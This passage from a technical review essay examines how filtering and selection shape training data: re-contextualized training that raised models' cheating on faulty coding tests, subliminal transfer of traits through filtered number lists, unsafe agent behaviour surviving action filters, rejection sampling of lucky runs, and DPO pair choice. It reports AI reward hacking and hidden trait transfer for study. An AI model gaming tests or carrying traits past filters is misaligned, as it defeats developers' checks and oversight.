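If the researchers had kept every honest answer, a task with a 50 per cent cheating rate would have contributed five times as many examples as one with a 90 per cent rate. Keeping one honest answer per task reduces this to about 1.5 times, and almost all moderately tempting tasks still contribute an example. This prevents tasks with low cheating rates from dominating the dataset merely because they produce more honest answers.

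The reply doesn't show how many of the most tempting tasks were missing from the training data, because it gives only an average cheating rate of 28 per cent and the rate could vary widely between tasks. If the model cheated 90 per cent of the time on 31 per cent of tasks and never on the others, about 11 per cent of all tasks would be missing, all of them tempting ones. The commenter had also proposed removing the tasks on which the model almost always cheats, from both the training and test sets. The researchers' procedure removed many such tasks from the training set only, so the test may have included kinds of temptation that the training data lacked.

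Missing tasks can't explain the result on their own. The change of prompt must also play a part, because both kinds of training used the same tasks and only one increased cheating. Missing tasks could still make the effect larger. Repeating the experiment using only tasks with cheating rates below 50 per cent, for both training and testing, would show how much, because almost no tasks would be lost with ten samples each.

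The filter may also select among honest answers within a task. On a task where the model cheats 90 per cent of the time, the surviving answer is one of the few in which it didn't. The model might have considered cheating and rejected it, or never noticed the faulty test. The overall figures for the reasoning traces don't distinguish these cases. Comparing traces from tasks with high and low cheating rates would show whether the filter had selected a particular kind of honest answer.

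### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Azarbal and colleagues also considered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's output even though nothing in that output seems related to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researchers give a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest without the system prompt. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

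The procedure has the same three steps as re-contextualization: sample under a prompt that encourages a trait, filter out visible signs of the trait, and train without the prompt. The main difference is that the lists of numbers left after filtering have no obvious connection with cats, whereas many of the remaining honest coding answers discussed the tests.

To separate the two explanations, Azarbal and colleagues used evidence that subliminal learning mostly fails when teacher and student are different models. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers also made the other models cheat more than standard training did, so they concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. Subliminal learning might still have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

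Later results weaken that test. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo fine-tuned small open models on number lists from teacher models with a favorite animal. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control student to name that animal, and the median increase in probability among such students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
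|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia models) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but it was more than chance would explain. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text, which is closer to coding answers than number lists are. An effect in GPT-4o could therefore still come from subliminal learning, though the visible discussion of tests is the simpler explanation.

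To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues next counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's lists. They then took lists written by an unbiased model and replaced every number with a random draw that matched those frequencies. These scrambled lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in larger OLMo models. When frequencies carry the trait, a filter that examines answers one at a time cannot detect it, because the difference, like the other effects of selection, is visible only across the dataset.

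Collecting more filtered data can make a trait of this kind easier to recover rather than dilute it, as the title of *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) states. The paper samples answers until a fixed number pass a filter that checks format and rejects explicit mentions of the trait. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss part of the effect, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to show related traits.

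### How robust subliminal learning is

Nief and colleagues consider the phenomenon fragile and attribute it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in a model with 160 million parameters after training all of them. LoRA therefore isn't always necessary, though both results can be right because the models and training settings differed.

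The effect also depends on the prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At one LoRA setting, the trained Qwen mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13 per cent with an empty system prompt. The original model's rate was 9 per cent. A developer who tests a model under only one prompt could miss a trait that appears under another.

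In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls and passed the preference along a chain of models using only digits and punctuation. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the original model mentioned them in none of its 300. With an empty system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity had shifted in the same direction as in the teachers that preferred owls.

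The filter affected this experiment too. Vo and colleagues measured eight teachers, and the filter removed more than 97 per cent of the answers from each of two. They chose two of the three teachers for their main chains because an unusually large share of those teachers' output passed. They caution that their rates describe these three chains and are not estimates for a randomly chosen teacher. One chain began with a teacher whose answers mostly failed the filter, and it did not pass the trait on.

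### Filtering unsafe actions

Two studies of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, found similar results for unsafe behavior. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic records of tool use. In test scenarios, the original model leaked information 4.6 per cent of the time. After training on adversarial records, it leaked information about 24 per cent of the time, whether or not the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions.

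A third model, trained on records that were benign from the start, leaked 15.5 per cent of the time. More than half of the increase after filtered training therefore also occurs with ordinary tool-use data. Only the remaining eight or nine points might reflect something specific to the adversarial source, such as traits that survived the filter.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) considers the possibility, raised by the commenter on the coding experiment, that a trait might pass to the student through which prompts survive the filter. Every retained record could then be harmless while the collection as a whole still carried the trait. As this idea predicts, in eight of ten conditions students showed more of the unsafe trait when the filter had kept less of the data. However, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 11 per cent of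 the time. The same pattern would also appear if teachers with a stronger trait both lost more data to the filter and passed on more of the trait.

With larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the trait still transferred, so transfer doesn't require heavy selection of prompts. The biased teachers wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, compared with about 65 for the original model. Control teachers without the trait wrote in the same terse style, but in tasks with several turns their students stayed close to the original rate of unsafe behavior. The style alone therefore couldn't have transferred the trait, and it isn't known what did.

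### Changing the prompt on purpose

Developers sometimes remove a prompt before training so that its effect lasts, a method called context distillation. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses this method to build the effects of medical and safety prompts into a model, so that the developer no longer has to supply the prompts. A commenter on the coding experiment argued that its result was an unwanted case of context distillation. The encouraging prompt influences everything the model writes, including answers that don't cheat, and training without the prompt makes that influence part of the model's ordinary behavior.

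If removing a prompt that encourages cheating makes the cheating spread, adding one to the data before training might limit it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) starts with data that contains an unwanted behavior and adds an instruction requesting that behavior, such as asking for code that works only on the given test. The hypothesis is that the model will associate the behavior with the instruction and not show it when the instruction is absent. The paper recommends choosing the instruction that most strongly elicits the behavior from the model before training.

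Inoculation prompting can hide a behavior without removing it. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The models rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but the system prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behavior back. Prompts about writing code also had some effect, even one that said "You write secure code".

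Azarbal and colleagues later reversed their procedure. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), their newer version samples answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and trains on them under prompts that permit it. The paper also cites evidence that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that part of its effect comes from using any fixed prompt during training, regardless of its content.

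That last finding suggests a control for the original experiment. Standard training always included a fixed system prompt and re-contextualized training didn't, so some of the difference between them may not come from encouragement to cheat. Researchers could sample honest answers under an irrelevant system prompt, then train one model with that prompt and another without it. If removing the irrelevant prompt raised cheating as much as removing the original one did, the content of the original prompt would matter less than Azarbal and colleagues supposed.

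## Agent runs chosen by outcome: selecting for luck

A run is an AI agent's complete attempt at a task, including its actions and what it reads after each one, such as a web page, a program's output or a customer's message. Developers often sample many runs, keep the successful ones and fine-tune a model on them. Some outcomes depend partly on chance, so this selection favors lucky runs even if developers measure every outcome exactly. The trained model can repeat the actions in those runs, but the same actions may not succeed again.

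### A gamble among the best runs

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.6. An agent that picks each action half the time gets an average reward of 0.8.

The developer samples eight runs and keeps the one that paid most. Each run has a 15 per cent chance of being a winning gamble, so the probability that at least one of the eight is a winning gamble is 1 − 0.85^8, or about 73 per cent. The developer keeps a losing gamble only if all eight runs pay nothing, which happens about once in 4,400 batches. About 73 per cent of the kept runs are therefore gambles. A model that copies them earns 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 1, or about 0.71, on average, which is less than it earned before training.

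| Runs sampled | Kept runs that gambled | Average payoff of kept runs | Average payoff of a model that copies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 73% | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 93% | 1.93 | 0.63 |

Choosing the best of two runs helps, because it mostly replaces losing gambles with safe runs. With more runs to choose from, winning gambles dominate the selected data, and the model trained on it gets worse even though the data looks better.

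The error resembles the one from an imperfect score, but a second judge can't correct it, because the kept run really did pay 2. To correct it, the developer has to repeat each of the eight sampled actions and rank them by average payoff. A gamble then beats the safe action only if it wins more than half of its tries. The chance of that is 30 per cent with one try, 16 per cent with five and under 2 per cent with 25. With 25 tries each, only 7 per cent of the kept actions are gambles, and a model that copies them earns 0.97. As the number of tries grows, the bias disappears, and the developer keeps a gamble only when all eight sampled actions were gambles.

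Repeating each of eight actions 25 times takes 200 runs. The developer could instead sample 200 ordinary runs, group them by action and compare the groups' average outcomes. This is easy when there are only two possible actions, but two long agent runs are almost never identical, so the developer must first decide which runs count as tries of the same action.

### Asking for a high return

Reinforcement-learning researchers found this problem in methods such as Decision Transformer, which learns from all recorded runs, good and bad. It learns to predict the next action from the situation and the run's return, the total reward from that point on. To get good behavior, the user asks for a high return. In the example above, a user who asks for a return of 2 gets a model that always gambles, because no safe run earned 2.

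In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach an outcome only if the outcome carries no information about the environment's chance responses. A return of 2 does not meet this condition, because the gamble succeeds 30 per cent of the time overall but every time in the runs that earned 2.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups before it trains the model. A neural network learns group labels that help predict the agent's actions, but it incurs a penalty if the labels also help predict the environment's responses. ESPER then replaces each run's return with an estimate of its group's average return. In the example, the average is 1 for the safe group and 0.6 for the gambling group, so a user who asks for a return of 1 gets the safe action.

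Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the average future reward of each action. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
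|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four. In its text, the return-conditioned model averages no more than 0.2, but the model did worse than ESPER in either case. For the game 2048, training on all 5 million frames instead of 5 per cent of them didn't help the return-conditioned model, as one would expect if the problem were bias rather than random error. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

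### When copying good outcomes works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave three conditions under which asking for a high return succeeds. At least a share α of the recorded runs must reach the requested return. At each step, the environment must give its usual response to an action with probability at least 1 − ε. The user must lower the request as the agent collects rewards. Under these conditions, if a run has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the average return falls short of the request by at most ε(1/α + 2)H².

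With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the bound rises to 120, which is more than the largest possible shortfall of 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The method may still work well on long runs, but low randomness at each step isn't enough to prove it.

In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, and a gamble gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the environment is nearly deterministic, since the gamble fails 99 times in 100. But a model asked for a return of 1 always gambles, so it averages 0.01 instead of 0.99. Best-of-n sampling is safer here if n is small. If the original model picks each action half the time, the best of eight runs is a gamble only about 4 per cent of the time. With 1,000 runs, the best is a gamble more than 99 per cent of the time.

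Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyzed a method closer to ordinary rejection sampling, which sorts all runs by return and copies the top fraction. Its guarantees are essentially the same, but it learns nothing from the runs it discards. That can matter even without randomness, because if a good run requires ten independent choices and the model gets each right 10 per cent of the time, only one run in 10 billion is good. Methods that estimate the value of individual actions can combine the good parts of different runs, although Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that these methods are often unstable in practice.

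### Successful runs as training data

Rejection sampling has become a standard way to train language-model agents, according to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). *BrowserAgent* (2025) applies rejection sampling to agents that browse changing websites.

In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) used rejection sampling to train a 9-billion-parameter model for programming tasks that take hours. They built 100,000 tasks from changes to public software projects. They used 50,000 tasks for rejection sampling, plus 3,000 harder ones that each chained five tasks together. A stronger model, Kimi K3, attempted these 53,000 tasks through three agent programs, which give a model tools for editing files and running commands. A run succeeded only if its code passed every test.

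| Agent program | Successful runs kept |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,159 |
| Codex | 13,583 |
| OpenClaw | 13,078 |

If Kimi K3 attempted each task once with each program, about a quarter of its runs succeeded. The agents had internet access and had to install the software they needed, so a run's success could depend on which web pages and package versions were available at the time. Zhang and colleagues say the filter ensures that the kept runs are correct, but one success is weaker evidence of correctness when a task involves much randomness.

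However, the reversal in the gamble example can't happen when every success counts the same. Suppose one tool succeeds 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and the agent uses each in half of its runs. The better tool accounts for 60 per cent of the successful runs, and a model that copies those runs succeeds 78 per cent of the time, up from 75.

With enough data, and a model whose input includes everything that happened earlier in the run, copying successes can't lower the success rate on a task. This follows from a formula by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, which applies at each step of a run. Copying successes multiplies an action's probability by the success rate after that action, divided by the average success rate at that point, so actions with above-average success rates become more common.

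Luck instead slows learning. If a developer keeps one successful run per task at random, the better tool's share stays at 60 per cent whether there are eight runs to choose from or 800. Without randomness, a tool that always failed would disappear from the data at once. A developer who also kept the failed runs could compare the tools' success rates and choose the better one every time. Both tools look perfect in the successful runs alone. Those runs also don't show how each tool fails, which matters if one of them occasionally deletes a user's files.

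*Marathoner* follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which compares eight runs of each task and uses the failures too. In the gamble example, this would tend to favor the safe action, because losing gambles count against gambling. The paper's results come from both stages together, so they don't show how much the model learned to imitate lucky runs during fine-tuning.

Another way to use failed runs is to judge their steps separately. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports a manual review of 20 failed runs in which at most 24 per cent of the steps could be classified as mistakes. Its method uses a second model to mark which steps are worth training on. This could keep a sound decision from an unlucky run in the training data, provided that the second model doesn't judge the decision by how the run ended.

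### How much chance agent tasks contain

Developers can reasonably reply that luck hardly matters when tasks are nearly deterministic. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests in their field were nearly deterministic, which had hidden the problem. Writing a solution to a mathematics problem involves no outside replies. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) accepts the deterministic assumption for such tasks but argues that it no longer holds when users and tools respond during a run.

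Programming in a sealed environment seems nearly deterministic. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) repeated 1,929 evaluations from the archive of a self-modifying coding agent, running the tests on each saved code change three times under normal conditions and three times with very little processing power. Only two evaluations gave varying results under normal conditions, both on the same task.

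Another 23 evaluations disagreed with the archive in all six repetitions. In nine of these, the tests needed a web address that the sealed environment couldn't reach. Seven followed a change in the list of required tests. The last seven had no known cause, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine. None of this changed which version of the agent ranked best.

These results suggest that chance plays a small part in grading. If one wrong solution in 1,000 passes by luck and a quarter of all solutions are right, lucky passes make up only 0.3 per cent of the kept runs, although the share is higher on tasks that the model rarely solves. But Ding and colleagues repeated only the tests, not the work that produced the code, so they couldn't detect luck in that work, such as a search that happened to find the right page. Even rare events add up over a long run. The *Marathoner* model averaged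 426 steps per task on one benchmark. If each step had a 0.1 per cent chance of an event that decided the outcome, 35 per cent of runs of that length would contain at least one.

Repeating tests on one machine can also miss some of the randomness. A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky and ran them on different hardware. Only 62 gave varying results, and 61 of the other 75 passed every time, in up to 100 runs each.

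The evidence for whole runs is less direct. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs per task from each of three models, on customer-service, tool-use and medical tasks where a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Simple classifiers trained on some of a task's runs could often predict the outcomes of the others. The best classifier for each model and benchmark ranked a successful run above a failed one 77 to 95 per cent of the time. This doesn't separate skill from luck, because the classifiers were given the environment's replies as well as the agent's actions. A developer could separate them by restoring the environment to the same point several times, repeating the same action each time and comparing the outcomes.

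*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classified 10.7 per cent of 1,136 passing programming runs as "lucky passes", with rates from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent depending on the model. It identified them by signs of poor work, such as blind retries and missing checks. Poor work isn't the same as luck, since an agent that keeps trying may succeed every time. The figure shows that passing the tests is a weak guide to how well an agent worked, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would pass if it repeated the task.

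### Lessons from a single outcome

Luck in one run can also affect later runs without fine-tuning, when an agent writes notes for them. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a record of one run that used either the more or the less reliable of two tools, and assigned the run's success or failure independently of the tool used. Each model wrote a lesson from the run. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, along with a log of both tools' long-run success rates, and chose a tool.

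When the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for models that read an irrelevant note. When the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson had almost no effect, and the corresponding rates were 0.4 and 0.3 per cent. The models were therefore misled by bad luck, whereas training on successful runs teaches a model to imitate lucky choices. But these models could use the log to correct their mistake, and a model fine-tuned only on successes sees no comparable record of failures.

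Three models never chose the worse tool after the better one failed, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1 per cent of the time. Most of the average effect came from cases with no statement in the log that failures were independent, where it could be reasonable to infer a continuing fault from a recent failure. Asking the writer to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the average rate from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Giving the writer the same instructions after successes and failures, with an option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1 per cent.

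## Preference pairs made from the best and worst answers

Preference training keeps one losing answer per prompt, whereas fine-tuning on winners discards them all. Usually the developer samples n answers to a prompt, marks the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the model to prefer the chosen answer. The data is therefore selected from both ends of the score distribution, and any rule for filtering the pairs also affects which prompts stay in the data.

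### What DPO does with a pair

A widely used method for training on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀, called the reference model. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β·[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant, often 0.1. The expression inside σ is the margin, which starts at zero and grows as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A pair's influence on the next update is proportional to σ(−margin). This is 0.5 at the start and below 0.05 once the margin reaches 3, so pairs that the model already separates well soon stop contributing.

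Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, it can fall while both answers become less probable. Gui and colleagues added a fine-tuning term to BoNBoN because of this problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied how it happens. One update on a single pair made the chosen answer and an answer with a similar meaning more probable, but one update on a whole dataset made many chosen answers less probable. They attribute the decrease partly to similarities between answers, which let an update for one pair affect the answers in another.

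Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently. For each answer, this model divides the answer's frequency among chosen answers by its frequency among rejected ones, raises that ratio to the power 1/β, and multiplies the answer's original probability by the result. If the chosen answer is the best of five and the rejected one is a separate, ordinary answer, the ratio is proportional to u⁴, where u is the answer's score quantile. With β = 0.1 this becomes u⁴⁰, which gives the distribution of the best of 41, so DPO can move a model much further than the selection that produced its data.

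The best and worst answers from one batch are not independent, since the chosen answer always has the higher score. Every pair therefore agrees with a single ranking, and the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin between chosen and rejected answers. If training continued indefinitely, the model would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, whether each pair came from two samples or 200. Developers stop training long before that, so n matters because it affects which pairs the model sees before training ends.

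### How the gap grows with n

For normally distributed scores, the worst of n answers is on average as far below the mean as the best is above it, so the expected gap between them is twice the best answer's expected distance from the mean. The table also continues two earlier examples, one in which quality and scoring error have equal variances and one in which answer length has a correlation of 0.4 with the score.

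| n | Expected gap, in standard deviations of the score | Pairs whose chosen answer is truly worse | Pairs whose chosen answer is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 8% | 76% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1% | 86% |
| 200 | 5.49 | under 0.1% | 95% |

The scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers both contain more error as n grows. The reward model tends to underrate the rejected answer as much as it overrates the chosen one, so in the example with equal variances, the true difference in quality is only half the difference in score. A larger n still makes the labels more reliable, because the true difference grows too.

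The last column shows a drawback of that reliability. With random pairs, the longer answer wins only slightly more often than the shorter one, but with the best and worst of 200 it nearly always wins. A model can then lower its loss by learning to write longer answers, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

### Choosing a less extreme rejected answer

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Finding the Sweet Spot*, 2025) tested whether more samples improve best-worst pairs. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and first fine-tuned the base versions on ordinary conversations. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they scored between 5 and 200 answers with the reward model Armorm. After DPO, they tested the models on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Their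 main measure was a win rate adjusted for answer length.

Increasing the number of samples, n, from 5 to 200 didn't reliably improve results. They fluctuated for one model and mostly declined for the others, though the instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly at first.

To find out which end was responsible, they sampled 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They kept the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, plus those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each starting model, 84 in all. The table gives the adjusted win rates, in per cent, when the chosen answer was the best of the 200.

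| Position of rejected answer | Llama, base | Llama, instruction-tuned | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| Mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

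All four models did best when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean. The peak is less clear for the Llama models, which did about equally well with rejected answers anywhere from the mean down to that point. With 805 questions, a win rate has a standard error of one to two percentage points. The larger effects came at the extremes. Win rates fell by 0.7 to 5 points when the rejected answer was the very lowest, and collapsed when it was nearly as good as the chosen one.

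Xiao and colleagues also say that, when the rejected answer was two standard deviations below the mean, the best chosen answer was usually the one two standard deviations above it. Their scores support this only for the Llama models, where choosing that answer beat choosing the highest-scoring one by 0.4 and 0.1 points. For both Mistral models, choosing the highest-scoring answer was better by about 1.5 points.

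If scores are normally distributed, the answer two standard deviations below the mean is roughly the fifth-lowest of 200, so it is surprising that using the lowest instead makes the results so much worse. Of the six kinds of pair that Xiao and colleagues tracked, pairs of the highest and lowest answers had the lowest training loss, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. Another possible reason is that the lowest of 200 answers may show a rare failure, such as endless repetition, and a model that learns to avoid it will answer much as before. Both explanations could be true, since a bizarre answer is also easy to tell from a good one, which would keep the training loss low.

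Their further test, of rejected answers three and four standard deviations below the mean, adds little. They found no substantial difference from using the lowest answer, but a set of 200 normally distributed scores includes one more than three standard deviations below the mean only 24 per cent of the time, so for most prompts the test picked the same lowest answer again.

These results fit Pan and colleagues' argument that the chosen answer's quality matters more than the rejected one's, as long as the two are clearly different. For the instruction-tuned Llama, moving the rejected answer from the mean to two standard deviations below it added 0.4 points. With the rejected answer kept at that lower level, moving the chosen answer from the mean to the maximum added 9.3 points.

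### The worst of five as a substitute

A developer with few samples can't estimate the mean and standard deviation well, so Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler rule. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of five random samples, and the chosen answer is the highest-scoring of all n. They call the worst of five "an effective proxy" for an answer two standard deviations below the mean.

If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five answers lies on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. It lies at least two below in just 11 per cent of batches, and a batch needs about 27 answers for its worst to average two below. Measuring from the sample's own mean and standard deviation doesn't help, because none of five scores can lie more than 1.79 sample standard deviations below their average. Xiao and colleagues use the worst of five as a substitute for an answer two standard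 deviations below the mean. They justify this by its results and don't address the gap between the two.

The rule may work because the rejected answer's exact position matters little. The worst of five answers is close to one standard deviation below the mean. Rejecting answers from that position was nearly as good as rejecting them from two standard deviations below for the Llama models, but more than two points worse for the Mistral models. The rule also limits the expected gap between the chosen and rejected answers, which at n = 200 is 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 5.5 between the highest and lowest of the same 200.

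With this rule, results generally improved as n rose from 5 to 200, although the instruction-tuned Llama did slightly worse at 200 than at 100. The gains over ordinary pairs from five samples were modest. The instruction-tuned Llama reached an adjusted win rate of 49.1 per cent with 400 samples per prompt, while Meng and colleagues reported 48.2 per cent with five. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it scored 37.3 with 400 samples and 35.2 with five. The gain over the old rule at the same n was clearer, as the old rule scored 42.0 per cent on the first test with 400 samples. Directly comparing the worst of five with the worst of 27 would show whether two standard deviations is the better target.

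### Pairing the best of K with an ordinary answer

Kim and colleagues analyzed a design that pairs the best of K answers with one more random answer, rather than the worst one. It labels each pair at random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in true reward, so the best-of-K answer usually wins but can lose. Because the labels reflect how much better an answer is, the ideal result of training no longer depends on K, provided the data covers every possible answer. A larger K can only change how quickly the model reaches that result.

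They studied this speed in a simple model where each answer is a number, the reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the model's answers are normally distributed around a mean that may miss the target. They derived an upper limit on the size of the gradient and a formula for the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguishes between nearby models. When the mean is far from the target, selecting the best of K raises both the limit and the Fisher information. When the mean is close to the target, the limit still rises, but the Fisher information drops to at most three-quarters of its value for two random answers.

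The paper's estimate of the benefit far from the target assumes that K is large enough for some answers to be close to it. If the mean is ten standard deviations from the target, the estimate implies that best-of-K pairs carry about 50 times as much information. With K = 16, the factor is only about 2.2, because the best of sixteen answers is still far from the target.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback. When they replaced the chosen answers with the best of several samples from the starting model, the resulting model won 52.7 per cent of comparisons with one trained on the original pairs. They then repeated the process using samples from this improved model. The second improved model won 52.1 per cent of comparisons with the first and 58.6 per cent with the model trained on the original pairs. The last comparison is between two stages of training and one,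 so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

### Rejected answers from smaller models

The rejected answer can come from a model other than the one being trained. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 75,752 programming tasks with correct GPT-4o solutions, then applied DPO on another 24,248 tasks. The chosen answer was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected answer always failed at least one test. Only the model that wrote the rejected answers varied.

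The table gives the percentage of sampled programs that passed on 5,000 new tasks. The model in the second column was trained on the chosen answers alone. Those in the third and fourth columns were also trained on rejected answers, sampled from the same model before and after the first stage of fine-tuning, respectively.

| Model in training | No rejected answers | Its own, before fine-tuning | Its own, after fine-tuning | Best smaller model's |
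|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| 32B | 64.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 | 65.5 |
| 72B | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.1 | 67.5 |

For the three smaller students, training against their own mistakes gave worse results than using no rejected answers. The last column shows the highest of three to six results, so its figures are biased slightly upward, but answers from every smaller Qwen model gave better results than both kinds of self-written answer. Cai and colleagues estimate that the smaller models also needed between 0.9 and 50 per cent of the computation.

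The advantage shrinks when the trained model always picks its most probable next token instead of sampling. The 72-billion-parameter model then passed 68.1 to 68.6 per cent of tasks with smaller models' answers and 68.0 to 68.3 per cent with its own. The choice of rejected answers seems to have affected less probable answers more than the most probable one.

In control experiments with the 14-billion-parameter model, using gibberish as the rejected answers gave 60.9 per cent, no better than using no rejected answers. Using a smaller model's programs gave 62.6 per cent when they were paired with their own tasks, 62.0 when they were reassigned to other tasks, and 61.7 when their tokens were also shuffled. Much of the gain therefore came from rejected text that looked like code, whether or not it attempted the task.

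Cai and colleagues also sampled eight candidates per task from each source and compared rejected answers to which the reference model assigned low probability with ones to which it assigned high probability. The low-probability answers worked better for every source. The largest difference was 63.1 against 61.9 per cent, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the source. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own mistakes often share most of their features with a correct solution, so DPO has little difference to learn from.

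This seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the lowest-scoring answers make poor rejected answers. However, an improbable answer doesn't necessarily have an extreme score, and Cai and colleagues compared likely and improbable candidates that passed the same fraction of tests. Their chosen answers also came from a stronger model. Where both answers would otherwise come from the model in training, taking the rejected one from a smaller model might be less useful, because the pair could teach the difference between the two models' styles.

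### Why findings about easy and hard pairs conflict

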